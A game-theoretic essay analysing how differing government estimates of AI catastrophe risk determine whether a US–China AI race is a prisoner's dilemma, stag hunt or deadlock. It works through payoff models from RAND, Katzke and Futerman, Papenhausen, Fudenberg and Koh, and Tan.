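# When rival states disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe: how a stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma

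## How fear of a shared catastrophe changes the game between two states

In an AI race between states, each government tries to have the most advanced artificial intelligence before its rivals do. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) think it plausible that whoever gets there first would gain new markets, strategic and military leverage, and influence over technical standards.

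A system strong enough to deliver all that might also escape the control of the people who built it, though experts disagree about how likely this is. In most arms races the winner at least benefits from winning, but a loss of control would harm both states. In this report, a catastrophe is an outcome that ruins both states whoever caused it, above all loss of human control over AI.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts can use its standard tools to work out when fear of a shared catastrophe changes the kind of game two states are in, and with it their chances of reaching an agreement.

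### Four outcomes, three games

Suppose each state has two choices. It can race, which means pushing on to the most advanced AI at full speed, or it can restrain, which means holding back. Both choose once, at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice first. From one state's point of view that makes four outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for the value (the payoff) of each:

- R, the reward: both states restrain.
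- T, the temptation: it races while its rival restrains.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it restrains while its rival races.

In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Talking is the dominant strategy, because each suspect does better by talking whatever his partner does. Racing is the dominant strategy for the two states, so both race although both would have preferred that neither did. Both governments would gladly sign a treaty against racing, but each would then do better by breaking it, so the treaty needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs.

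In a stag hunt the top two payoffs swap places, so the order is R > T > P > S. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag. If one of them chases a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. No hunter has a reason to leave while the others stay, but one who expects another to leave does better to chase a rabbit too. The game therefore has two equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone): both states restrain themselves, or both race. A treaty holds without penalties as long as each state is confident enough that the other is keeping it. A state's required trust is the lowest probability of its rival's restraint at which it would choose restraint itself. Some writers call the stag hunt an assurance game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the second name for the race for superintelligence.

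In deadlock, a state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, typically with the order T > P > R > S. Such a state would gain nothing from a treaty of mutual restraint. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that one such state is enough to rule out a bargain that benefits both. He advises analysts who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why two states failed to act on a common interest.

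*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a numerical example. In each round of its game, the payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two players who always develop unsafely earn more than two who always play safe, unless they lose everything. The risk of that builds up with unsafe play. Over a whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the chance of ruin passes about 13%, the safe players can expect more, which turns the deadlock in the single-round payoffs into a dilemma over the whole game.

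The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Kenneth Waltz applied it to international relations in 1959. Writers on AI tend to cite the version in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which treats the stag as disarmament and the rabbits as arms, and compares the game with the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis observed that a state in the prisoner's dilemma has both offensive and defensive reasons to defect, whereas a state in a stag hunt defects only because it fears that another will.

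### A model with numbers

A small model shows how fear can move a state from one game to the other. It follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, and it assumes the following:

- If neither state builds advanced AI, nothing changes and both get 0.
- A state that wins the race and keeps control of its system gets +1. The loser gets −1, because the winner's gain comes at the loser's expense.
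- In a catastrophe both get −9.
- If both race, each wins half the time.
- Only the winner's system matters, since the first to arrive can defeat or prevent any later one.

The remaining quantity is p, the probability of catastrophe if a state builds advanced AI in a race.

Mutual restraint is worth 0 by assumption. A state that races alone is sure to win. It gets +1 if it keeps control (probability 1 − p) and −9 if it loses control (probability p), for an average of (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. In a mutual race, each state is equally likely to win or lose, so the +1 and −1 cancel out on average, leaving only the expected loss from catastrophe, −9p. A state that restrains alone gets −1 if its rival keeps control and −9 if the rival loses control, for an average of −(1 − p) − 9p, or −1 − 8p.

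If a state is sure its rival will restrain, its payoff is 0 from restraint and 1 − 10p from racing, so racing is better only if p is below 10%. This 10% is the switch point, the perceived risk above which a state would rather restrain than race, provided its rival restrains. In general, the switch point is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the catastrophe, here 1/(1 + 9).

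| Outcome for the state | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | +0.80 | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Both race (P) | −0.18 | −0.45 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| It restrains alone (S) | −1.16 | −1.40 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| Order | T > R > P > S | T > R > P > S | T = R > P > S | R > T > P > S |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | switch point | stag hunt |

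These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be, and a ratio of nine is useful mainly because it gives a round switch point. A government that put the ratio at 99 would switch at 1%. One reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, because the winner could shape the whole future by its own values. That would put the switch point at 50%. Two governments could therefore agree exactly on p and still be in different games because they disagree about the stakes.

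### What fear leaves in place

Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive reasons fits this model. The offensive reason to race is what a state gains by racing against a rival that restrains itself, T − R, which equals 1 − 10p and falls to zero when p reaches 10%. The defensive reason is what a state gains by racing against a rival that also races, P − S. The term −9p appears in both payoffs and cancels, leaving 1 − p. At a perceived risk of 20%, racing leaves the state worse off by 1 if its rival restrains itself, but better off by 0.8 if its rival races. Even a government that thinks catastrophe is very likely would therefore rather join a race already under way than stay out, unless it thinks catastrophe is certain.

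The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues behaves in the same way, from different inputs. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI eventually, so restraint means going slower rather than stopping. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and has the two equilibria of a stag hunt when it is smaller. With A = 3, B = 1 and x = 0.25, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as c rises past 0.5. If the rival accelerates, a country loses c whichever pace it chooses, so c doesn't affect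 its choice, just as −9p doesn't in the base model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this cancellation as if it always applies. It argues that in a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking first, because the threat of retaliation makes waiting safe. In the race to AGI, it argues, waiting does not lower the chance of global catastrophe, so the threshold for deploying a system stays the same however severe the catastrophe would be. In the base model, that is true only when the rival races. If the rival would hold back, a state that also holds back removes the danger altogether, so its fear of catastrophe counts fully in favor of restraint. The paper and the base model therefore differ over whether the rival might hold back.

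The model's assumptions of equal stakes and equal odds don't affect the switch point, which compares only mutual restraint with racing alone, but they do hide the possibility of deadlock, in which a state prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt. If losing is worth −0.5 instead of −1, a mutual race is worth 0.25(1 − p) − 9p, which is positive for any p below about 2.7%. A government that put the risk at 1% would then be in deadlock. With equal stakes, a state that expects to win a mutual race 70% of the time is in deadlock when p is below about 4.3%, while its weaker rival is not in deadlock at any level of risk.

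The assumption that only the winner's system matters affects the result more. In the comments under the essay, its author grants that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraint might be the best choice even against a racing rival. In the extreme case, both projects finish and each carries its own separate risk p. Joining the race then nearly doubles a small risk, and restraint becomes the better reply to a racing rival once p passes 1/9, or about 11%. Above that figure, the game is one that Oye calls harmony, in which each state restrains whatever the other does. The game is a stag hunt only when p is between 10% and 11%. Something similar happens if two racers cut more corners than one. The base model sets all this extra danger at zero, which is a pessimistic assumption about whether a worried state might hold back alone.

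### Each government has its own matrix

In these formulas, p is a government's perceived risk, the probability it assigns to catastrophe. A government that believes the risk is 2% will act on 2% even if the true figure is 40%. Jervis made the general point that in matters of security, decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, even if they are mistaken. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the choice between racing and pausing likewise depends on how bad states think a catastrophe would be. Each state therefore has its own payoff matrix. A state is worried if its perceived risk is above the switch point and unworried if it is below.

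Governments sometimes write such a matrix down. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that weighed up railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. It did not mention the fourth outcome, mutual restraint, in which neither would build.

The essay on LessWrong uses a single risk estimate, p, for both sides. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that the two countries see the same benefits and risks, and they list "differing perceptions" among the limitations of their model. But suppose one government puts the risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The same four outcomes then form a stag hunt for the first government, which would keep a treaty if it trusted its rival to do the same, but a prisoner's dilemma for the second.

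## The view that shared danger makes restraint stable

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and a rival that puts it at 20% are in different games only because the switch point lies between their estimates. Some writers think rivals would rarely be split this way, because any government with a good reason to race has an equally good reason to fear racing. Their argument covers even a government that cares only about its own survival, since such a government would still lose everything if its AI escaped control.

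### Why the case for racing is also a case for fear

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, and ask what the race would be like if those beliefs were true. Those people think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, meaning it could overpower any state without superintelligence. They also think rival governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

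Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to bring a serious risk of war. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it undid nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the loser could still threaten to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the system was finished, betting that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. The rival might not attack if it hadn't realised that superintelligence could be decisive, but then the racer would have nobody to race against. The racer could try to keep the project secret, but they think this is unlikely to work at that scale. The rival might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

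They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive advantage. If a system can defeat the world's armies, the government that built it can't stop it either. A decisive advantage also probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual lead. Control is hardest when improvement is sudden, since methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

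The remaining danger they describe is domestic. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, could overpower the rest of the country too. This is a good argument against Americans who want to win the race in order to protect liberal democracy. It is less persuasive to a government that has already concentrated power, or to officials who expect to hold it. The danger of war applies to more governments, because one that is sure its engineers can control superintelligence may still expect a rival to bomb its data centres.

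### Turning the dangers into payoffs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two informed, rational states would each prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed the other wouldn't. They illustrate this with a payoff table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, the table, read in the usual way, gives it 0 and the other state 2. That would make restraint the dominant strategy, and trust wouldn't matter. But their text describes a trust dilemma, so the 2 and the 0 were probably swapped.

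With those two numbers swapped, a state that thinks its rival will restrain with probability q can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better once q passes 1/9, so the required trust is about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the required trust would be 50%. This is the basis for their claim that treaty verification could be far from perfect. The more the two states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less trust each needs.

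Katzke and Futerman also think verification would be easier than for most weapons. States often reject arms control because inspectors would learn too much about their other military secrets. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that outsiders could see without entering, and it would look different from most civilian AI work. They admit that verification could become harder if developers learned to train such a system across many scattered sites, or with much less computing power.

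Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion in steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They first lower the mutual race to 1 because of the risks it creates. Racing is still dominant, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. They then lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they say that racing is no longer dominant.

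This is true only in the strict sense. Against a rival that restrains, racing and restraint now tie at 3, while against a rival that races, racing is still better by 1. A state with these payoffs would restrain only if it were certain that its rival would too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the risks of AI only when both states race, and a state racing alone could also lose control of its system. If its payoff were reduced at all for that risk, restraint would be the better response to a rival that restrains.

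### What the fear of losing changes

Vaughn Papenhausen's *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to people who think that fear of losing rules out any agreement. One of them, Hunter Ash, pointed out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. A state that held back could not retaliate once its rival's system was running. Ash concluded that mutual restraint would require a probability of doom "well north of 50%".

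Papenhausen replies that the switch point doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose the race if both sides restrain or if it races alone. So a government that dreads a Chinese or an American victory has the same switch point as one that would merely dislike it.

The dread does matter for required trust, however. In the base model, losing was worth −1 and catastrophe −9. Suppose instead that a government thinks losing would be as bad as catastrophe, which is how Katzke and Futerman describe a state at the mercy of its adversary. The required trust then works out as follows:

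| Perceived risk | Required trust if losing is worth −1 | Required trust if losing is worth −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 7% | 29% |

Both columns start from the same switch point, as Papenhausen says they should. But at a perceived risk of 20%, the government that dreads losing needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Ash was wrong that the game must be a prisoner's dilemma, but his worry is a good reason to expect that mutual restraint will be hard to achieve in a stag hunt.

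Katzke and Futerman give an example of how restraint could fail. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad. A government that wants to survive will accept the 10% risk and continue. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the present race in much the same way. It says Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Neither case shows that the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, since two states that both fear catastrophe will also race if they distrust each other. In the American example, a treaty that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

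The fact that countries and companies are racing also doesn't settle which game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes might be for checkers. They behave as if they were in a chess tournament, but their incentives may be those of a different game.

### Restraint when each side can respond

In the models so far, each state chooses once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two selfish firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

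In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed. The firms face no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, disaster can strike at any time. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety research. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The firms can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace, which roughly means keeping level with safety research.

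What they do depends on the effective hazard, a constant hazard that would hurt two racing firms as much as the changing one they actually face. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. There are then two cutoffs, at 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. Both firms do better when both race than when both pace, so this is a deadlock.
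- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing is not.

The top range has no counterpart in the base model, where a state always gains by joining a race already under way unless catastrophe is certain. Here the leading firm determines how much danger both firms face. If it slows down, both are safe until its rival catches up, and above the upper cutoff this safe period is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, even if the rival never slows. Just below the cutoff, racing is only slightly better. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows can expect 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396 if it waits for the rival to catch up.

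In the middle range, pacing lasts because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once. A firm might like to race alone, but it couldn't do so for long, so it only has to prefer both firms pacing to both racing. That condition is easier to meet than the one that sets the switch point. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build a lead before its rival reacts, and pacing in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay.

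### How much disagreement restraint can survive

A disagreement about risk changes the game only when the two governments' estimates fall on opposite sides of the switch point. Suppose the switch point is 10%. If one government puts the risk at 15% and its rival puts it at 60%, each would keep a treaty that it trusted the other to keep, despite the 45-point gap. If the estimates are 5% and 15%, the gap is only ten points, but the first government would break the treaty. If they are 1% and 8%, both governments would race, as they would if they agreed on either figure.

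Even when both governments are above the switch point, a wide gap between their risk estimates can cause some trouble. In the base model, a government that puts the risk at 15% needs to be 63% sure of its rival's restraint before it holds back, while one that puts it at 60% needs to be only 7% sure. Inspections that satisfy the more frightened government may not satisfy the other. Better inspections can solve this problem, but no inspection will help with a government that would rather race even when it is sure of its rival's restraint.

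None of these models includes such a disagreement, and Fudenberg and Koh assume a single hazard that both firms know. But their condition for lasting restraint must hold for each firm separately. This suggests that, with the cutoffs above, pacing would still be possible if the firms estimated the hazard at 0.6 and 0.9, but not if they estimated it at 0.4 and 0.9.

So the view depends on both governments being worried, and Papenhausen's evidence for this comes mostly from people who run AI companies. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. For governments, Papenhausen cites only one speech, in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control,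 and admits that he finds it hard to interpret. Company heads may influence what governments believe, but governments decide whether to sign treaties. Even the company heads' estimates only just reach the base model's switch point of 10%, where a state is indifferent, and Altman's "not zero" could be on either side of it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument can hold even without evidence that governments are worried now, as long as a government would become worried by the time it had a reason to race. They argue that a state that doesn't understand the power of superintelligence has no motive to race for it, and that a state that does understand should see the dangers too. The second claim is weaker than the first, because a government could believe both that superintelligence wins wars and that its engineers will keep it obedient. A government could also build superintelligence unintentionally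 while competing for ordinary economic and military advantages, without ever having understood its power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Papenhausen quotes, also expects governments to form the two beliefs together, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He wrote in 2024 that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, and will be too tempted to break an agreement. In the base model, this awareness raises both the value of winning and the perceived risk. Whether it helps or hurts restraint depends on which grows faster, and neither side has measured that.

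A better reply is that the switch point may be well below 10%. A government that puts the risk at 5% is worried if it thinks catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good, which is not an extreme view of human extinction. Leaders may weigh the outcomes differently, though. A commenter on Papenhausen's essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely, which would make winning worth much more to that leader. Papenhausen doubts that government decision-makers are thinking about this yet.

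Cooperation could also lower the switch point by bringing other benefits. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call AI a stag hunt mainly because of such benefits, including commercial gains and fewer dangerous misunderstandings. If these were worth 0.5 to each state in the base model, half as much as victory, and a state lost them by racing, the switch point would fall from 10% to 5%. A government that put the risk at 2% would still race. It would choose restraint only if the benefits were worth more than 0.8, nearly as much as victory.

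## The view that one unworried government is enough to restart the race

Suppose only one of the two governments is worried. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, its rival puts the risk at 5%, and each knows what the other believes. The rest of the base model is unchanged, with winning worth +1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, so the switch point is still 10%.

| Outcome for the state | Worried state (p = 30%) | Unworried state (p = 5%) |
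|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −2.00 | +0.50 |
| Both race | −2.70 | −0.45 |
| It restrains alone | −3.40 | −1.40 |

If the worried state restrains, the unworried state gains 0.5 by racing. If the worried state races, the unworried state gains 0.95 by racing, since it gets −0.45 instead of −1.40. Racing is therefore the unworried state's dominant strategy. The worried state has no dominant strategy and would restrain if its rival did. But it knows that its rival will race, so it races too, getting −2.7 instead of −3.4.

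This game is a stag hunt for the worried government and a prisoner's dilemma for the unworried one, and it has the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments race in the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual restraint to this outcome.

More fear on the worried side wouldn't change this. At a perceived risk of 60%, the worried state would get −5.4 from a mutual race and −5.8 from restraining alone, so it would still race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a sufficiently frightened state pauses even if its rival doesn't. In the base model, the lower of the two estimates decides the outcome, so spreading concern would stop this race only if it raised the unworried government's estimate from 5% to above 10%.

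Better inspections wouldn't help either, even though a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% needs to be only 26% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

A government can be unworried without being reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to be responsible are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. The worried state in the example accepts such a risk for the same reason.

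### The same split in the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues come close to this case but don't work it out. In their model, a country accelerates regardless of what its rival does if the extra prize from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c, the harm that acceleration does to both countries.

Abraham and colleagues apply the model to the United States and China in two situations, each of which they call a "shared assessment". If both governments judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will accelerate. If both judge that the risks are greater, they can cooperate, provided each can verify what the other is doing.

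Giving each country its own c is enough to model the case they leave out. With the same figures as before (A = 3, B = 1 and x = 0.25), the extra prize is 0.5. Suppose one country puts the harm from acceleration at 1 and the other puts it at 0.2:

| Outcome for the country | Harm of 1 | Harm of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Both accelerate | 1.0 | 1.8 |
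| It keeps to the baseline alone | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one follows. By their own estimates, they end up with payoffs of 1.0 and 1.8, when each could have had 2.0.

The split can arise even if both governments agree about how dangerous the technology is. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country might be better able to push the risks of AGI onto others. That country's own c would then be low.

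### If the unworried state would still like a treaty

In the central example, the unworried state loses 0.45 in a mutual race, so it prefers a treaty to a race. It would like even better to sign the treaty and cheat, unless cheating is likely to cause a mutual race.

Suppose the worried state watches its rival and starts racing as soon as it sees the rival race. Let d be the chance that it notices and catches up in time. Cheating is then worth 0.5 × (1 − d) − 0.45 × d to the unworried state, which is negative once d passes 53%. A government that sees less danger is harder to deter:

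| Unworried state's perceived risk | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 8% | 22% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 1% | 91% |

When the worried state can respond to the unworried state's choice, the unworried state should believe its threat to join a race, because the worried state would rather join one than be left out. The same preference leads the worried state to race when both states choose only once.

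This is a simple form of the reply from repeated play. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they play repeatedly, care enough about the future, and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

Abraham and colleagues think the standard repeated game fits AGI badly, because AGI arrives only once and ends the game. In their version, the two countries choose a pace in every round, and each round has some chance of producing AGI. Until AGI arrives, both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. They can adopt a "grim trigger", in which both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

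The country that puts the harm from acceleration at 0.2 would accelerate in the single-round game. Over repeated rounds, if interim returns are the same at either pace, it keeps the agreement as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 40%. If it breaks the agreement, it can expect the extra prize of 0.5 only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other country responds. But it then suffers the harm of 0.2 whenever AGI arrives, because both countries will be accelerating by then.

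The gains countries make before AGI arrives complicate this reply. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can last when AGI is distant and countries gain more in the meantime from the baseline pace than from mutual acceleration. But they may gain more from acceleration. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, about nine rounds will pass before it arrives. A country that puts the harm at 1 would then prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint if racing added 0.12 per round. Commercial and military gains from faster progress could therefore outweigh even a large danger if it seemed far enough away.

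Fudenberg and Koh also study a grim trigger. Their two firms can differ in how much they profit from AI, but not in how dangerous they think it is.

Their formula for hidden progress can still show the effect of a difference in beliefs. This example uses the earlier profit figures and assumes that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research and that the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 will keep pacing if its rival would see a breach within about 0.61 units of time. A firm that puts it at 0.6 will do so only if its rival would see the breach within about 0.09 units. Whatever the unit of time, the less worried firm has to expect detection about seven times as fast, so monitoring that is fast enough to restrain the worried side could be far too slow to restrain the other.

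Repetition can also intensify the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give both the most growth. Competition intensified when Root added repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added existential risks that build up over time. That fits the table of detection chances, where the threat of a mutual race loses its deterrent effect as the perceived risk approaches zero.

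Repeated play is a better reply to this view when AGI is years away than when it is close. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but acknowledge that it may rise as the technology advances. In the example above, the agreement would be at risk once that chance passed 40%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan describes how an agreement could end this way. If monitoring showed a lagging country that its rival was about to deploy AGI, the laggard might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

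### If the unworried state would rather race

An unworried government might also want victory more than the base model assumes. Suppose winning is worth 2 instead of 1, while losing is still worth −1. A mutual race is then worth 0.5(1 − p) − 9p, and racing alone is worth 2(1 − p) − 9p. This gives three ranges:

- Below a perceived risk of about 5.3%, the government prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, so it is in deadlock.
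- From about 5.3% to 18.2%, it is in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 18.2%, it is in a stag hunt.

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% is just inside the range for deadlock. It gets 1.45 from racing alone, 0.025 from a mutual race, 0 from mutual restraint and −1.4 from restraining alone. Its rival can no longer deter it by threatening to race too, because even if the rival were certain to detect its racing, the resulting mutual race would leave it slightly better off than the treaty would.

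A bargain would have to offer this government something on top of mutual restraint. If detection were certain, anything worth more than 0.025 would be enough. If the worried state would detect cheating in time only 80% of the time, the offer would have to be worth at least 0.31, because otherwise the government could do better by racing in secret and risking detection. Poor monitoring therefore increases what a bargain must offer, even where monitoring alone could not secure one.

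Whether one unworried government is enough to restart the race depends heavily on how bad governments think defeat would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states as regarding disempowerment by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting the assumption would make racing more tempting in some cases, especially when the perceived risk is low.

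The base model treats defeat as much milder than catastrophe. If defeat were as bad as catastrophe, at −9, a government that put the risk at 5% and valued victory at 1 would get −4.25 from a mutual race. It would still be tempted to race alone, but an 11% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter it, compared with 53% before. A greater fear of defeat therefore makes the unworried state easier to deter, although it also makes the worried state slower to trust.

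### If each state trusts only its own AI

So far each government has used a single figure for the risk, whoever builds the system. But a government may think that its own engineers are careful and its rival's are not. Suppose each puts the risk at 5% if it wins the race and at 50% if its rival wins:

- Racing alone is worth +0.5, because its own system is the only one that matters.
- Mutual restraint is worth 0.
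- A mutual race is worth −2.25, because each side wins half the time.
- Restraining alone is worth −5.0, because the rival's system is then sure to come first.

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two frightened states. Each believes that a mutual race has a 27.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, nearly as high as the worried state's 30% in the central example. If asked how dangerous the race was, both states' leaders would sound ready for a treaty. Yet each state would break the treaty if it expected the other to keep it, because it believes that racing alone carries only the 5% risk from its own AI. Warnings about AI in general, or about the rival's AI, won't change this game unless they also make each government doubt the safety of its own AI.

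In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calls the same situation the "saviour's trap". A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. This "saviour premium" equals the damage from catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the risk the country sees in its rival's deployment and the risk it sees in its own. In the numbers above, the premium accounts for 4.05 of the 5.5 gained by deploying first rather than second. Tan concludes that those who most fear catastrophe, and most distrust their rival's precautions, have the strongest incentive to race.

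Greater fear of catastrophe gives a state more reason to race only if its rival is going to deploy. Suppose catastrophe is worth −20 instead of −9. The premium on racing when the rival races more than doubles, to 9, but racing alone is now worth −0.05. The state would badly want to beat a rival that raced, but would hold back if it trusted the rival to do the same. Greater fear has turned its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, though one that requires a lot of trust.

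The threat of a mutual race also deters states like these more effectively. If a state values catastrophe at −9, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passes 18%, because a mutual race could expose the cheater to a system it considers deadly.

Tan's examples of this attitude are heads of AI companies. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Musk's launch of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. These cases show that intelligent people can greatly fear AI and still be confident in the AI they build themselves, but they don't show that governments think the same way.

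### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

Tan's main claim is more sweeping. If it is right, it hardly matters whether the unworried government changes its mind, because two thoroughly worried governments would race as well. His argument compares deploying AGI first with coming second. Suppose that AGI is worth V to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other, that it costs I to build, and that a catastrophe does damage D to both. Then:

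- The country that deploys first can expect (1 − p)V − pD − I.
- The country that comes second can expect −pD.

The term −pD appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/(1 − p), however large D is. But V must be greater than (I + pD)/(1 − p) for the country to expect a better outcome than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a country deploys a system that it expects to make it worse off.

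With D = 9 and I = 0.1, a government that puts the risk at 30% is in the suicide region for any V between about 0.14 and 4. If V is 1, it expects −2.1 from deploying first and −2.7 from coming second. Doubling D leaves the lower threshold unchanged and raises the upper one to nearly 8. Tan therefore concludes that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger without discouraging anyone from racing.

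The algebra is correct, but as in the base model, the expected loss cancels only if the rival deploys. If the rival would hold back, not deploying means that nobody deploys, so −pD appears only in the payoff from deploying.

Tan derives a threshold for a nuclear first strike that has the same formula as the upper threshold for AGI, (I + pD)/(1 − p), except that p is now the chance that the strike fails. The two cases differ only in whether waiting is safe. Fear of retaliation makes waiting safe in a nuclear standoff, as a rival's restraint would in an AI race.

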